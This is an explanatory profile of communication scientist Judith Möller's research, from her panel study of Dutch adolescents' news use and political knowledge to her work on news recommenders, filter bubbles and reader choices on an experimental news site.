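# Judith Möller: A Career in Political Communication Research from Amsterdam to Hamburg

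## Doctoral research on media and young citizens, to 2013

Judith Möller, who also publishes as Moeller, is a communication scientist who studies how people use news and how political information affects them, especially when software selects it for each person. She was born in Arnstadt, Germany, in 1984 and received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in December 2013. Her last position there was associate professor of political communication, and Universität Hamburg also lists an associate professorship in Trondheim, Norway. On 1 February 2023 she became professor of empirical communication research in Hamburg, a joint appointment of the university and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI). She has been a director of the institute since March 2025 (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Judith Möller Appointed to the Board of Directors at the Leibniz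 Institute*, 2025).

Möller's field, political communication, is the study of how political information reaches citizens and affects their knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Researchers analyse news coverage, run experiments and survey large samples of the public. Much of Möller's later work concerns news recommenders, software that selects and ranks articles for a reader, and the fear that algorithms put people in a filter bubble, where they see mostly content that fits their existing interests and opinions. She began with an older question, how teenagers become citizens and whether the media help or hinder them.

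Möller wrote her doctoral thesis at the Amsterdam School of Communication Research (ASCoR), part of the University of Amsterdam. Claes de Vreese supervised the thesis, and she defended it on 6 December 2013. She spent one year of the project in Zurich as a guest of Frank Esser, whose team ran a similar survey in Switzerland over the same period. Esser later sat on her doctoral committee. Damian Trilling, a fellow doctoral student, was one of her paranymphs, the ceremonial assistants at a Dutch defence.

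*Growing into citizenship* (Möller, 2013) belongs to research on political socialisation, which Möller defines as the lifelong process in which people acquire the knowledge, norms, values and behaviour relevant to their political system. In an influential definition from 1965, society imprints its norms on the young person. Möller objected that people seek out information and choose their own political experiences, that parents, teachers, friends and media all influence the process, and that it continues into adulthood. She chose to study late adolescence because school friends and teachers lose influence then while media gain it, and because people who vote in their first two elections tend to keep voting.

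### Why question the same teenagers again

People who follow the news know more about politics. This may be because they learn from the news, or because people who already know about politics are more interested in following it. A survey that questions each person once can show only that the two are correlated. An experiment can show which causes the other, because the researcher decides who sees the news. But it takes place in a laboratory, the participants might never have chosen to watch that news themselves, and the effect may fade soon afterwards.

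A panel survey questions the same people several times. Researchers can check whether those who knew more in the first year were following more news by the second, allowing for how much they followed to begin with. They can use the same answers to check whether news use predicts later knowledge. The survey records the order of events, but it cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, an inspiring teacher might increase both knowledge and news use in the same pupil.

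Möller's panel consisted of Dutch adolescents aged 15 to 18 at the start. The research firm GfK recruited them to match the population on age, gender and education, and they filled in the questionnaires online. In June and July 2010, 1,653 took part. A year later 1,186 of them answered again, and 888 did so in the summer of 2012. (The table of fieldwork dates and two other chapters of the thesis date the first wave to 2010. The 2011 date in one chapter is a misprint.) A fourth, very short questionnaire followed in September 2012, just after a general election, and 746 respondents returned it.

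### Adolescents and adults across Europe

The first of the four studies, *The differential role of the media as an agent of political socialization* (Möller and de Vreese, 2013), used existing interviews from the European Social Survey, which questions roughly 2,000 people per country in each round. Möller and de Vreese combined the rounds from 2002 to 2010 and selected respondents aged 14 to 20. The article reports 5,657 such respondents, the text of the thesis chapter reports 6,935, and the individual models include between 4,178 and 5,574. More than 90,000 older respondents served as a comparison.

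The study compared two opposing expectations. The first was that people who follow the news learn what is going on and how politics works, and so should participate more. The second, known as media malaise, was that media breed distrust and withdrawal. Scholars first blamed negative political coverage for this, but the evidence pointed more towards entertainment, which portrays the world as violent and dangerous. Since most of the adolescents could not yet vote, the study measured participation by whether they had signed a petition or boycotted a product for political reasons in the past year.

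News use had no detectable link to signing petitions or boycotting among 14- to 20-year-olds, and only a small positive one among those over 21. The article's abstract reports the positive link between news and political consumption without mentioning this age difference, which makes the result sound more relevant to adolescents than it is. Entertainment use was associated with less participation in both age groups. Among adolescents, each additional unit of daily entertainment use (the thesis counts in hours) was associated with about 3 per cent lower odds of having signed a petition and about 4 per cent lower odds of having joined a boycott. The link between entertainment use and lower political trust was only marginal in this age group.

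These figures have two weaknesses. The survey had no question about entertainment, so entertainment use was calculated by subtracting news from total media use, which means it included advertising and educational programmes. Each person also answered only once, so the figures cannot rule out that adolescents who care little about politics prefer other programmes.

Adolescents signed more petitions and boycotted more products in countries that scored higher on an index of democratic quality, which covers health, gender equality and corruption as well as political freedom. The prediction had been the opposite, because earlier work suggested that young people in a smoothly running democracy see little need to get involved. Möller's tentative explanation is that petitions seem like a waste of effort where government responds poorly to public opinion.

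### The spiral of political learning

Möller used the panel mainly for the second study, in which she proposed that political knowledge and news use form an upward spiral: knowledge leads to more attentive news use, which in turn increases knowledge. A reader who already knows what a coalition is can follow a report on coalition talks more easily, remembers more of it and has more reason to read the next one.

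Möller measured knowledge with the same four multiple-choice questions in each wave. The questions covered why democracies have more than one party, what the United Nations is for, who would protest if a government cut taxes on investment income and raised them on salaries, and what problem a country faces when birth rates fall and people live longer. She chose topics that did not depend on current news because she wanted to measure lasting knowledge. Since respondents might remember repeated questions, she also put them to 200 adolescents outside the panel in 2011, and their answers did not differ significantly from the panel's. To measure news use, she asked respondents how often they used 22 outlets and multiplied the total by their self-reported attention to the news.

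Möller analysed the answers with growth curve modelling, which here fits a straight line to each person's scores over time. If a girl gets two questions right in 2010, two in 2011 and three in 2012, the starting height of her line shows where she began and the slope shows how fast she gained. The model estimates these lines for the whole panel at once, with an average start, an average slope and the spread of individuals around both. Möller fitted one set of lines for knowledge and another for news use. To test the spiral, she then added paths from knowledge in one year to news use in the next, and from news use in one year to knowledge in the next.

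| Path | 2010 to 2011 | 2011 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to later news use | 0.40 (significant) | 0.85 (significant) |
| News use to later knowledge | 0.004 (not significant) | 0.01 (significant) |

Both effects in the last column are small, and they cannot be compared as a ratio of 85 to 1 because they are in different units. Knowledge runs from zero to four correct answers, while news use has an average of about 12 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of between 10 and 11. One more correct answer in 2011 was associated with 0.85 points more news use in 2012, or about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. In the other direction, ten more points of news use, a big difference between two teenagers, were associated with about a tenth of an additional correct answer.

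Other results support the case that knowledge was the stronger influence. Knowledge predicted news use in both intervals, while news use predicted knowledge only in the second. When Möller ran a separate, more conservative regression for each direction, the effect of knowledge on news use was modestly larger (0.14) than that of news use on knowledge (0.08). The difference was clearest when she left out attention and measured only how often respondents used the outlets. Exposure then had no significant effect on later knowledge, but knowledge still predicted exposure. It seems that teenagers learn little about how democracy works from having the news on in the background.

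The model fit the data significantly worse without the cross-paths, or with them in only one direction, which supports influence both ways. Other results fit the spiral less well. If knowledge and news use feed each other, the gap between well-informed and badly informed adolescents should grow, but in the panel those who started with low knowledge gained more. Möller attributes this to a ceiling, which is plausible because the average respondent began with about two and a half correct answers out of four, and anyone with four could not improve. But a test that easy cannot show a widening gap even if there is one. Average news use did not rise significantly, and its growth rate was not significantly correlated with that of knowledge. The starting levels of the two were correlated, so whatever started the spiral did so before the age of 15.

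The chapter later appeared in the journal *Communication Research* as *Spiral of Political Learning* (2019), with the same finding about which side was stronger. *News media use and political engagement among adolescents* (2017), a related three-wave panel study of political interest and the intention to participate, found mixed support for the idea that news use and engagement reinforce each other. Möller returned to the problem with Shehata and Kruikemeier in *Internet use and political interest* (2018), which used a longer, six-wave panel.

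### Feeling competent and turning out to vote

The third study examines internal efficacy, a person's sense of understanding politics well enough to take part, which is distinct from political knowledge. Möller measured it with one standard survey item, on whether politics sometimes seems too complicated for someone like the respondent to follow. She analysed 729 members of the panel over the first three waves and separated the news sources that the spiral study had combined.

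Each additional day a week of newspaper reading was associated with a rise of 0.09 on the seven-point efficacy scale, compared with 0.06 for news websites. Television news, which over 80 per cent of respondents watched at least weekly, had no significant effect. Möller then added to the model what she called civic messaging, which included posting or forwarding political messages, signing petitions online and joining discussions. The newspaper effect fell to 0.05 and the news website effect disappeared. Civic messaging had a coefficient of 1.29, but this is for each step on a scale of "never", "sometimes" and "often", and fewer than 15 per cent of respondents had ever done any of these activities.

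Möller argues that adolescents gain confidence from discussing or passing on a political message because they have to think about it first. But confidence could just as easily come first, since someone who feels at home in politics will be readier to post about it, and this study does not test both directions as the spiral chapter does. Her claim that the panel ruled out an unobserved third cause goes too far. Her method, a random-effects regression, draws partly on differences between people as well as on changes within them, so a stable trait such as self-confidence could still explain both. She did compare it with a model that uses only changes within persons and found no significant difference, which partly addresses this concern.

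Among 612 respondents in the fourth wave, those with higher efficacy were more likely to report having voted in their first election. The coefficient of 0.46 means that each additional point on the seven-point efficacy scale raised the odds of voting by about 58 per cent, though Möller puts the figure at nearly 50. Education was the only other factor in the model with a significant effect. Because people tend to claim that they voted when they did not, the questionnaire offered several face-saving ways to admit to not voting, such as saying that one normally votes but could not this time.

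### A casting show for a political party

The last study examines whether broadcasters could do something about this. *Lijst 0* was an eight-part Dutch television series that ran before the parliamentary election of June 2010. Contestants auditioned to lead a new youth party, viewers chose the winner by text message, and the party then stood in the election. It won 7,456 votes, about an eighth of the number needed for a seat.

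Möller's interest in the show *Lijst 0* came from media scholar David Buckingham's argument that young people ignore politics because they are excluded from it. They cannot vote, they seldom appear in the news, and political debate does not use their language. *Lijst 0* had young protagonists, topics close to its audience's lives and a style that suited that audience. But some contestants sang or danced at their auditions, and critics worried that the show made politics look silly. Möller therefore expected viewers to be more active in politics but also more cynical about it.

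The first wave of the panel took place shortly after the election, which let her test both. Of the 1,653 respondents, 280 had seen at least one episode. They were no more cynical than the rest, even though 44 per cent of them thought the candidates were not ready to be politicians. But on a list of 26 activities, such as wearing a T-shirt with a slogan or using an online voting guide, they had taken part in an estimated 0.8 more than otherwise similar non-viewers. The programme's standardised effect was 0.05, compared with 0.18 for political education at school and 0.28 for ordinary news use.

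The gain appeared to be greatest among adolescents with little interest in politics. This would be good news, because such campaigns usually reach the people who need them least, but the result passed only a one-sided significance test. The study also took no measurement before the broadcast, so politically active teenagers may have been the ones who tuned in. Möller considered this very likely and controlled for political interest, which only partly addresses the problem. The study shows that viewers were more engaged than comparable non-viewers, but not how much of the difference the programme caused.

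### How much the panel can support

By the last wave, 55 per cent of the original respondents had dropped out. The panel's make-up by age, gender and education stayed roughly the same, but Möller conceded that people might have left for reasons connected with what she was studying. Teenagers bored by politics, the group that prompted the research, probably had little reason to fill in a third long questionnaire about it, so the findings are most reliable for those who stayed.

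The measure of news use is another weakness. Respondents estimated how many days in a typical week they used each outlet, and nobody verified their estimates. The list of outlets could not cover the many blogs and websites where they might have encountered politics, and Möller did not analyse the content of what they read or watched. As she put it, she could investigate only half the picture. The waves were also a year apart, a long time in the life of a 16-year-old, so the study could miss short-lived effects.

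Möller also warned against assuming that the results would hold outside the Netherlands, a rich and settled democracy. The European comparison gives some reassurance, since media effects varied little across the continent, but it used cruder measures and did not cover non-democracies. The panel supports the modest claim that, among Dutch adolescents around 2010, political knowledge tended to come before attentive news use, which then added a little to knowledge. It cannot reliably show how much a particular newspaper or programme would teach a particular pupil.

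Möller wrote that the media "cannot do wonders" with a disengaged youth and are not to blame for its disengagement, but that any influence they have on participation tends to be positive. She drew three lessons from this for anyone who wants to bring young people closer to politics.

The first lesson is that families and schools have to teach young people enough basic knowledge to make sense of the news, which can then build on it. This follows most directly from the panel, although the growth model did not test where the knowledge came from. The second lesson is that political news has to reach young people with subjects and a style that mean something to them. The evidence for this is mainly *Lijst 0*, a single programme in the unusual weeks before an election, and Möller recommended such formats only as a supplement to ordinary news.

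Möller's last piece of advice was to give adolescents a part in political communication through online forums, chats and discussions. She wrote that those who take part learn the most about politics. But her study measured how competent they felt, and she did not test whether civic messaging also made them better at answering the four questions.

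## The Personalised Communication group and the test of news recommenders, 2014 to 2019

In her doctoral research, Möller asked teenagers which news outlets they used and how often. Such questions work best when a news site shows everyone the same articles. By the mid-2010s, the BBC, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and others were experimenting with news selected for each reader, so two people could follow the same outlet and see different articles.

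In November 2014 the University of Amsterdam (2014) advertised for postdoctoral researchers in law and communication science to study this change as part of Personalised Communication, a joint initiative of ASCoR and the university's Institute for Information Law (IViR). Claes de Vreese, who had supervised Möller's thesis, led the initiative with Natali Helberger, a professor of information law. The first posts were to start in January 2015, and the project officially launched on 24 September, according to IViR's *Personalised Communication project launched*. Möller worked in the group as a postdoctoral researcher at ASCoR and was publishing with it by March 2016.

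The group wanted to know whether personalised communication makes opinions more extreme and electorates more polarised, or helps citizens learn about and take part in politics. It also asked what the law should protect, for example how much privacy people can expect and how diverse their media choices need to be. The initiative covered health and commerce as well as politics, according to IViR's *Personalised Communication*.

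Helberger also ran PersoNews, a separate project that dealt only with news. The university funded Personalised Communication, while PersoNews had a Starting Grant of 1,479,515 euros from the European Research Council, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Helberger planned a team of two communication scientists and two doctoral candidates in law. The two project teams worked closely together, and Möller's best-known study from this period acknowledges funding from both projects.

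De Vreese contributed knowledge of political communication, and Helberger contributed media law and theories of why a democracy needs diverse media. Damian Trilling, who had been a doctoral student alongside Möller, brought computational methods, which let researchers analyse far more articles and reading records than they could code by hand. Bram van Es, a physicist and research engineer at the eScience Center in Amsterdam, helped build the software that collected and processed the group's tracking data.

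### The evidence on filter bubbles in 2016

Eli Pariser coined the term filter bubble in a 2011 book, and by 2013 an expert group advising the European Commission was warning that filtering could harm democracy. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2016) compared such warnings with the available research. Its six authors included Möller, Trilling, de Vreese and Helberger.

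The review separates two kinds of personalisation. In self-selected personalisation, people choose content they agree with, as when an opponent of immigration skips reports on its economic benefits. In pre-selected personalisation, a website or platform chooses for them, often without their knowledge. The fear of filter bubbles is mainly about pre-selection, but most of the evidence concerned self-selection.

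That evidence was fairly reassuring. People do prefer news that suits their views, but it is much less certain that they avoid other news. Heavy users of partisan media also use more mainstream news than average, and most Europeans still got their news from traditional sources, above all public television. American studies linked one-sided news diets to more extreme opinions, but the effects were small, and results from a two-party system are a poor guide to a country like the Netherlands, where more than ten parties compete.

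Researchers had studied pre-selection much less. One study found that personalisation changed about 11 per cent of Google searches, but nobody could tell whether that was a lot. Another suggested that people's own choices influenced what they saw on Facebook more than the algorithm did, but other scholars disputed the study's validity. News sites had hardly begun to personalise.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues concluded that there was "no empirical evidence that warrants any strong worries about filter bubbles". They limited this conclusion to the present and warned that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's main source. They acknowledged that no comprehensive study had yet examined the effects of pre-selection, so their review shows that nobody had demonstrated harm, not that none existed. One of their arguments was that personalisation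 did not work very well, since only one to five in a thousand people click on a targeted advertisement. However, they conceded that people may ignore advertisements simply because they dislike them.

For *Shrinking core?* (2016), Möller, Helberger and colleagues surveyed 1,556 people in the Netherlands to examine whether personalised news reduces the set of issues that a whole society discusses. They found no sign that it does. Users of personalised news were more interested in less discussed topics, but Möller and colleagues attributed this to age and education, since younger and better educated people both preferred such topics and used more personalised news.

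### Seven ways to recommend an article

In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) criticised the debate for treating "the algorithm" as a single thing, although recommenders work in different ways and have different purposes. Because a survey cannot show what the software itself does, they simulated several recommenders on the same material, so that differences in the results could come only from the method of selection.

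The material came from *de Volkskrant*, a progressive quality newspaper whose website showed a box of recommended articles beside each story. For 1,000 articles published between 19 and 26 September 2016, the researchers simulated which three articles from a pool of 21,973 would appear in that box. They also had the reading histories of 500 randomly selected users.

Imagine a reader who usually reads about economics and has just opened a report on a football match. The study compared seven ways of filling the box:

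- Human editors pick three articles to go with the football report. These were the newspaper's real recommendations, and they served as the benchmark.
- A popularity recommender picks the articles that most people are reading. Popular articles become even more popular, and the others disappear from view.
- Item-based collaborative filtering picks what other readers of the football report have also read.
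- Item-based semantic filtering picks articles that resemble the football report, for example in their words or topics.
- User-based collaborative filtering looks for people whose whole reading history resembles this reader's, and picks what they have read.
- User-based semantic filtering picks articles that resemble those in the reader's own history, which here probably means economics.
- A random recommender gives every article in the pool the same chance.

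News sites usually combine several of these and may also favour recent or paid content. Many add a few random items, partly to collect data on readers' other interests. Someone who first visits a site during a football World Cup may read nothing but sport for days. If the site then offers only sport, it will collect no evidence that this person cares more about economics.

### What diversity is for, and how to measure it

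Most earlier studies measured diversity by whether people saw political views they disagreed with. Möller and colleagues considered this too narrow, especially for countries with many parties. They argued that the right measure depends on what citizens need from the news, and that theories of democracy differ on this.

Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto had worked on this question in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (2018), which set out three reasons for wanting people to encounter diverse content. If the aim is individual autonomy, a good recommender gives people more choice and lets them adjust its settings. If the aim is deliberation, it shows people opposing views so that they can understand each other and compromise. In an adversarial view of democracy, conflict matters more than consensus, so a recommender should promote minority and critical voices,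 even if that makes its selection less balanced.

Möller and colleagues used a slightly different set of theories and linked them to things a computer can measure. In a participatory democracy, the news should help people become politically active, so the share of political content matters, and a partisan or rousing tone is acceptable. Deliberation calls for a calm and informative tone. In a competitive democracy, citizens mainly need to know what the problems are and who can best solve them, which suits a factual or critical tone. A procedural view puts more weight on rights such as privacy and free expression, and the test is how well a recommender responds to the individual.

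The researchers measured how far each recommended article was from the one on the screen. To compare topics, they used a statistical model that sorted the vocabulary into 50 topics, based on which words tend to occur together, and gave each article a weight for every topic. They then placed the topics on a two-dimensional map, with related topics close together, and calculated the distance between two articles from their weights and the positions of the topics.

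Software scored each article's tone from negative to positive and from objective to subjective. To compare the newspaper's sections and the tags its staff had attached to the articles, the researchers also used a language model that places words with similar meanings close together. They used the same model to estimate how close each article was to the word "politiek", Dutch for politics.

They also calculated how varied the mix of sections was. Shannon entropy, a standard measure, is higher when there are more sections and when articles are spread more evenly among them. Rao's quadratic entropy, which comes from biodiversity research, also accounts for how different the sections are. Its formula is Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two sections and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The result is the average distance between the sections of two articles drawn at random with replacement.

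Suppose a recommender offers four articles, two on national politics and two on foreign affairs. Each section has a share of 0.5, and the distance between these related subjects is 0.2. Pairing politics with foreign affairs gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the reverse pairing gives another 0.05. Pairs from the same section add nothing, so the total is 0.1. If two articles on biology, at a distance of 0.8 from politics, replace the two on foreign affairs, the total rises to 0.4. Shannon entropy is the same for both sets because it depends only on the shares.

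Both measures can be high even when a small section is missing, so the researchers added versions that replace each share p with (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives rare sections more weight.

### How the software compared with the editors

The table gives the average results on four of the measures. Higher figures mean more diversity, and the units differ from column to column.

| Recommender | Topic distance | Section distance | Tag distance | Shannon entropy |
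|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 91.3 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Popularity | 95.6 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Collaborative, item-based | 90.0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Semantic, item-based | 94.4 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Collaborative, user-based | 116.0 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Semantic, user-based | 96.2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Random | 114.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The software matched or outperformed the editors on nearly every measure. But the editors were not a demanding benchmark, since they often recommended articles from the same section as the one being read. Only the popularity recommender stayed closer to that section, with a section distance of zero. This is odd, because recommending by popularity should give everyone the same list, and it suggests that the simulation picked the most popular articles within each section.

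Tone and political content differed little between the recommenders, including random selection, so these measures could hardly have detected any narrowing.

The most striking result came from user-based collaborative filtering, whose topic distance was 27 per cent higher than the editors', a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Möller and colleagues concluded that using reading histories can substantially increase topic diversity, at least in the short run.

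This holds only for collaborative filtering. With semantic filtering, using reading histories barely changed topic distance and lowered tag distance from 0.46 to 0.42. Relative to the spread of the scores, that drop is about as large as the gain from collaborative filtering. The researchers' statement that personalised recommendations showed no reduction in diversity is therefore too strong.

The gain from collaborative filtering is also hard to interpret. On topics, sections and tags, user-based collaborative filtering was almost indistinguishable from random selection. It may have found varied articles that readers would enjoy, but a recommender with too little data to find similar readers would produce similar figures, and 500 histories are not many for a pool of almost 22,000 articles. The simulation could not show which explanation was right because nobody read the recommendations.

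Measuring distance from the article on the screen has a further problem. If the economics reader opens the football report and the software recommends three articles about interest rates, the topic distance is large, even though the recommendations are on this reader's usual subject. To detect a filter bubble, researchers would need to look at everything the software recommends to one person. Möller and colleagues listed this as an option but chose to analyse individual recommendations to avoid averaging. The entropy figures are somewhat reassuring, since they measure the mix of sections, and user-based collaborative filtering had the highest Shannon entropy of all.

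### What repeated clicks might do

The main objection to the study is that it simulated a single round of recommendations. On a real site, readers' clicks influence what the software recommends next. If a site shows slightly too few articles about science, readers will click on fewer of them, and the software may then show fewer still, so a small bias that is harmless in one round could grow over hundreds. Trilling later made this process the subject of *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*.

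Möller and colleagues acknowledged this. They had found less common topics under-represented, and wrote that in a system with feedback these topics would inevitably decline unless someone protected them. They suggested deliberately giving niche content a larger share of recommendations than it had of the supply, and called for tests on working news sites over several months. They wrote that a bubble could also form if people kept choosing whatever fit their views from a varied set of recommendations, until the set itself narrowed.

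The choice of newspaper limits the findings too. A recommender can only select from the articles available, and *de Volkskrant* offered a wide range of topics of consistently high quality. The results may not apply to a partisan site or a social media platform. The study also did not measure viewpoints, so two columns for and against the same tax cut could count as nearly identical in topic, although this kind of difference matters most in the debate on filter bubbles. According to the University of Amsterdam, Möller later joined a team that won a four-year grant for "Inside the filter bubble", a project that aimed to identify biases in the perspectives that individuals get from their news.

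The study establishes that recommenders differ, and that several common designs can produce a first set of recommendations about as varied as the editors' own. The title claims more than this, because an algorithm that narrowed the news only after months of clicks would still deserve some of the blame.

In *Interested in Diversity*, Bodó, Helberger and colleagues (2019), including Möller, pointed out that the usual story of a downward feedback spiral assumes that people dislike diversity and that algorithms reduce it. If readers want varied news and the software registers this, the same process could make recommendations more diverse.

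To find out what readers want, they used a survey of 1,556 Dutch adults from October and November 2015, apparently the same one as in *Shrinking core?*. On seven-point scales, respondents agreed fairly strongly that there is some news everybody should know about (average 5.5) and were mostly unwilling to let websites track their clicks on political sites to personalise content (2.3). How much people valued personalised news was linked to the diversity and depth they expected from it.

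The rest of the argument is theoretical. Newspapers that depend on loyal readers have a reason to meet the demand for diversity, because people who trust a paper and find it interesting will stay with it. But younger and less educated people may miss out. Bodó and colleagues found that they used little news that was not personalised and cared little about diverse recommendations, so software that responds to its users would have little reason to show them diverse news.

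This makes a beneficial loop plausible for some readers, but the survey could not detect one because it recorded attitudes at only one point in time. People who say they value varied news may still click on the same subjects every day. Commercial incentives are also mixed. Helberger, interviewed about PersoNews for CORDIS's *Algorithms are reshaping our newsreading habits. Should we worry?*, said that many recommenders are meant to match users' preferences and keep users on the site for advertising, which she considered legitimate but short-term.

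### From simulations to readers

Researchers from the Amsterdam group have since worked on both gaps the 2018 study left, the design of better recommenders and the behaviour of real readers. Vrijenhoek's doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), which Helberger and de Vreese helped supervise, addresses how to turn ideas about democracy into working software. In *What is news?*, Loecherbach, Möller and colleagues (2026) mapped the diversity of people's news experiences using digital trace data, records of what people do online.

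A recommender that provides more diverse news may not change its readers much. In the experiment *It ain't easy*, 715 people read news that varied in how strongly the language encouraged action and in how much space it gave to alternative voices. The researchers measured support for policies, tolerance of political outcomes and of other groups, and political participation. Once they allowed for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, the diversity of the news had very small effects at best. The experiment was a one-off, so it could not show whether such effects add up over time. The researchers also found that extreme forms of diversification may make readers less satisfied, which would weaken a publisher's commercial reason to offer them.

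## Niche audiences, reader choices and advice to regulators, 2017 to 2022

After her postdoctoral work, Möller became assistant professor of political communication in Amsterdam. She held that title by April 2019, and die medienanstalten's press release of 1 October 2020, *Vorgehen gegen Desinformation ist fundamental für die kommunikative Basis unserer Gesellschaft* (2020), still lists her under it, so her promotion to associate professor probably came between that date and her move to Hamburg in February 2023. The undated announcement of her promotion, *Judith Möller appointed associate professor of Political Communication & Journalism*, also reports her appointment as adjunct associate professor in the Department of Sociology and Political Science at the university in Trondheim.

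In 2017 she was a fellow at the HBI, in a research network on the "algorithmed public sphere". This is her first documented tie to the institute she now helps to direct. In Amsterdam she and Theo Araujo co-directed the Digital Communication Methods Lab under Claes de Vreese, according to the lab's *People*.

### Advice to the Dutch media authority

Around the end of 2017, Moeller and Helberger reviewed 16 studies in *Beyond the filter bubble*, a report for the Dutch media regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media. The large studies of everyday news use found little evidence that algorithms narrow what people see. The studies that did find filter bubbles either looked at unusual groups, such as conspiracy theorists on Facebook, or were small experiments, one of them with 93 university students. Moeller and Helberger had doubts about experiments on students, who don't represent the population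 well, and about the largest study, which covered 10.1 million Facebook users and was a collaboration with Facebook.

They concluded that filter bubbles did not affect most Dutch people to a large extent. About 53 per cent of media users got their news through traditional channels and only 17 per cent online. The audiences of most big news brands also overlapped politically, though *de Volkskrant*, the newspaper in Möller's 2018 recommender study, was one of two exceptions. But they expected recommendations to improve, and thought that people might then forget that software was choosing for them, because readers notice suggestions when they are clumsy.

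Moeller and Helberger considered other problems at least as pressing. People who find politics tedious could use personalisation to avoid it altogether, while engaged readers learned more and more. Platforms with vast amounts of data could also draw audiences away from the traditional media that kept Dutch news diverse.

They advised regulators to monitor what people actually encounter and to decide what diversity should mean on a social media platform. They said lawmakers could encourage recommenders that take diversity into account, or that let users choose between different ways of ranking. They also warned that exaggerated fear of filter bubbles might discourage European publishers from using recommenders to inform readers better. The report, which later reached the Dutch Parliament, does not specify when a news diet becomes too narrow. The two acknowledged that researchers had not yet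 agreed on how to measure a news diet.

### Fringe bubbles

Two of the reviewed studies show how an average can mislead. Katharina Zweig and Cornelius Puschmann separately analysed the same German data, almost six million automated searches from the browsers of 4,379 volunteers before an election. Zweig found that users who searched for a candidate had about 80 per cent of their results in common, but Puschmann found small clusters of users whose results were entirely different from everyone else's.

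Both can be right, because if two people in a hundred see only fringe sources, the average hardly changes. At that rate, the Amsterdam group's survey of 1,556 Dutch adults would have included about 31 such people, too few to analyse reliably. People who distrust institutions may also not answer surveys.

Möller's next project focused on these small groups. In 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded her a Veni, a personal grant for early-career researchers to pursue their own ideas. The project, whose title begins "Vocal, Visible and Vaulting?", examines how filtering algorithms and AI affect niche audiences, according to the University of Amsterdam.

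In an interview with ASCoR (2020), Möller said that most people in the Netherlands run little risk of ending up in a filter bubble, because they use several news sources and news makes up less than 5 per cent of an average Facebook timeline. But she suspected that researchers were looking in the wrong place, and that bubbles might form among people with radical or unusual opinions. She called these "fringe bubbles".

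Someone who doubts that vaccines are safe may stop mentioning it because friends and family react badly, which communication researchers call the spiral of silence. On social media the same person finds others who agree, and the filtering software supplies more of them, until a huge number of people seem to share the doubt. Möller called this the "spiral of noise". The group becomes loud enough to be newsworthy, and ordinary news media then carry its views to people outside the bubble.

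Möller's other examples were climate sceptics, the yellow vest protesters and the opponents of a Dutch intelligence law, whose campaign led to a referendum. She thought the process might draw people towards extreme opinions and weaken social cohesion, but did not consider it always harmful, because a democracy needs to listen to minorities.

All of these movements became famous, so they cannot show how often fringe groups become widely known or whether algorithms were decisive. The campaign against the intelligence law might have forced a referendum without algorithms. Möller planned to address this by also asking why some groups never reach the news.

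She has continued this research in Hamburg. *Using computational methods to study niche audiences*, by Möller and Linnert, describes a study that combines survey answers with YouTube data donated by users. The researchers use software to classify the videos and identify possible fringe bubbles, then examine whether exposure to fringe issues is related to how people perceive public debate, how they participate and what they think of democracy. The abstract gives no results.

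### What individuals read

The project "Inside the filter bubble" approached the same problem differently, by trying to record each person's news diet in detail. NWO and the eScience Center funded the work, which involved communication scientists and computational linguists from two Amsterdam universities and computer scientists from CWI, a research institute in the same city. The grant paid for two research engineers and a doctoral student.

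The team planned to build a phone app that would record which news articles people read. Language software would then identify the topics, perspectives and frames in those articles. A frame is the angle from which a journalist presents a subject. Two reports on asylum seekers may use similar words even when one focuses on costs and the other on a duty to help. Möller's 2018 simulation could not have reliably distinguished them. According to *Tracking the Filter bubble*, the team wanted to use both kinds of data to find out how far recommenders and people's own choices narrow the news they read, and how one-sided news affects political knowledge and attitudes.

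Möller also studied browsing data with Puschmann, Bob van de Velde and Lisa Merten, a doctoral student at the HBI. They distinguished three routes to online news: using a search engine, using social media, and habitually going straight to a news site. *News website, search engine or social media?* (Möller, van de Velde and Merten, 2019) reported that rather different characteristics predicted a preference for each route, which suggests that "online news use" is too broad a category. But browsing records only show what people did on the sites as they existed at the time.

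For *Is this a click towards diversity?* (2021), Loecherbach, Welbers and colleagues built a news website to test different designs in an experiment. The site showed nine current articles from Dutch news providers in a three-by-three grid, each with a headline, a short teaser and a topic label. Möller was one of the five authors, all members of the "Inside the filter bubble" team, although the money came mainly from Helberger's PersoNews grant.

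A commercial panel company recruited the participants, and 247 of them used the site over about two weeks between October and December 2019. They made almost 23,000 choices, not counting articles outside the nine main topics. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw a random selection of news. For the other three, the site personalised six of the nine articles. Two of these groups had different recommenders that learned from their clicks, and the third got articles based on topics they had chosen themselves.

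| Selection of articles | Participants | Median articles chosen | Median visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57 | 94 | 17 |
| Recommender based on similar articles | 81 | 71 | 15 |
| Recommender based on topics | 67 | 58 | 14 |
| Reader's own settings | 42 | 56 | 11 |

In this study, personalisation was associated with fewer articles read and fewer visits, although publishers often assume that it keeps readers on a site for longer. Loecherbach and colleagues suggest that these readers found what they wanted sooner. The random group's high figures may also partly reflect attempts to get a better page, since participants had to click on one of the nine articles even if none appealed to them, and had to collect points to finish the study.

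Participants chose the article in the top left corner 31 per cent of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 8 per cent. On phones, which showed the articles one below the other, the top article got more than half of the clicks. Position had a similar effect for most topics, though a smaller one for topics in which a reader had no interest at all. An editor or a recommender could therefore get people to read more varied news by moving it up the page.

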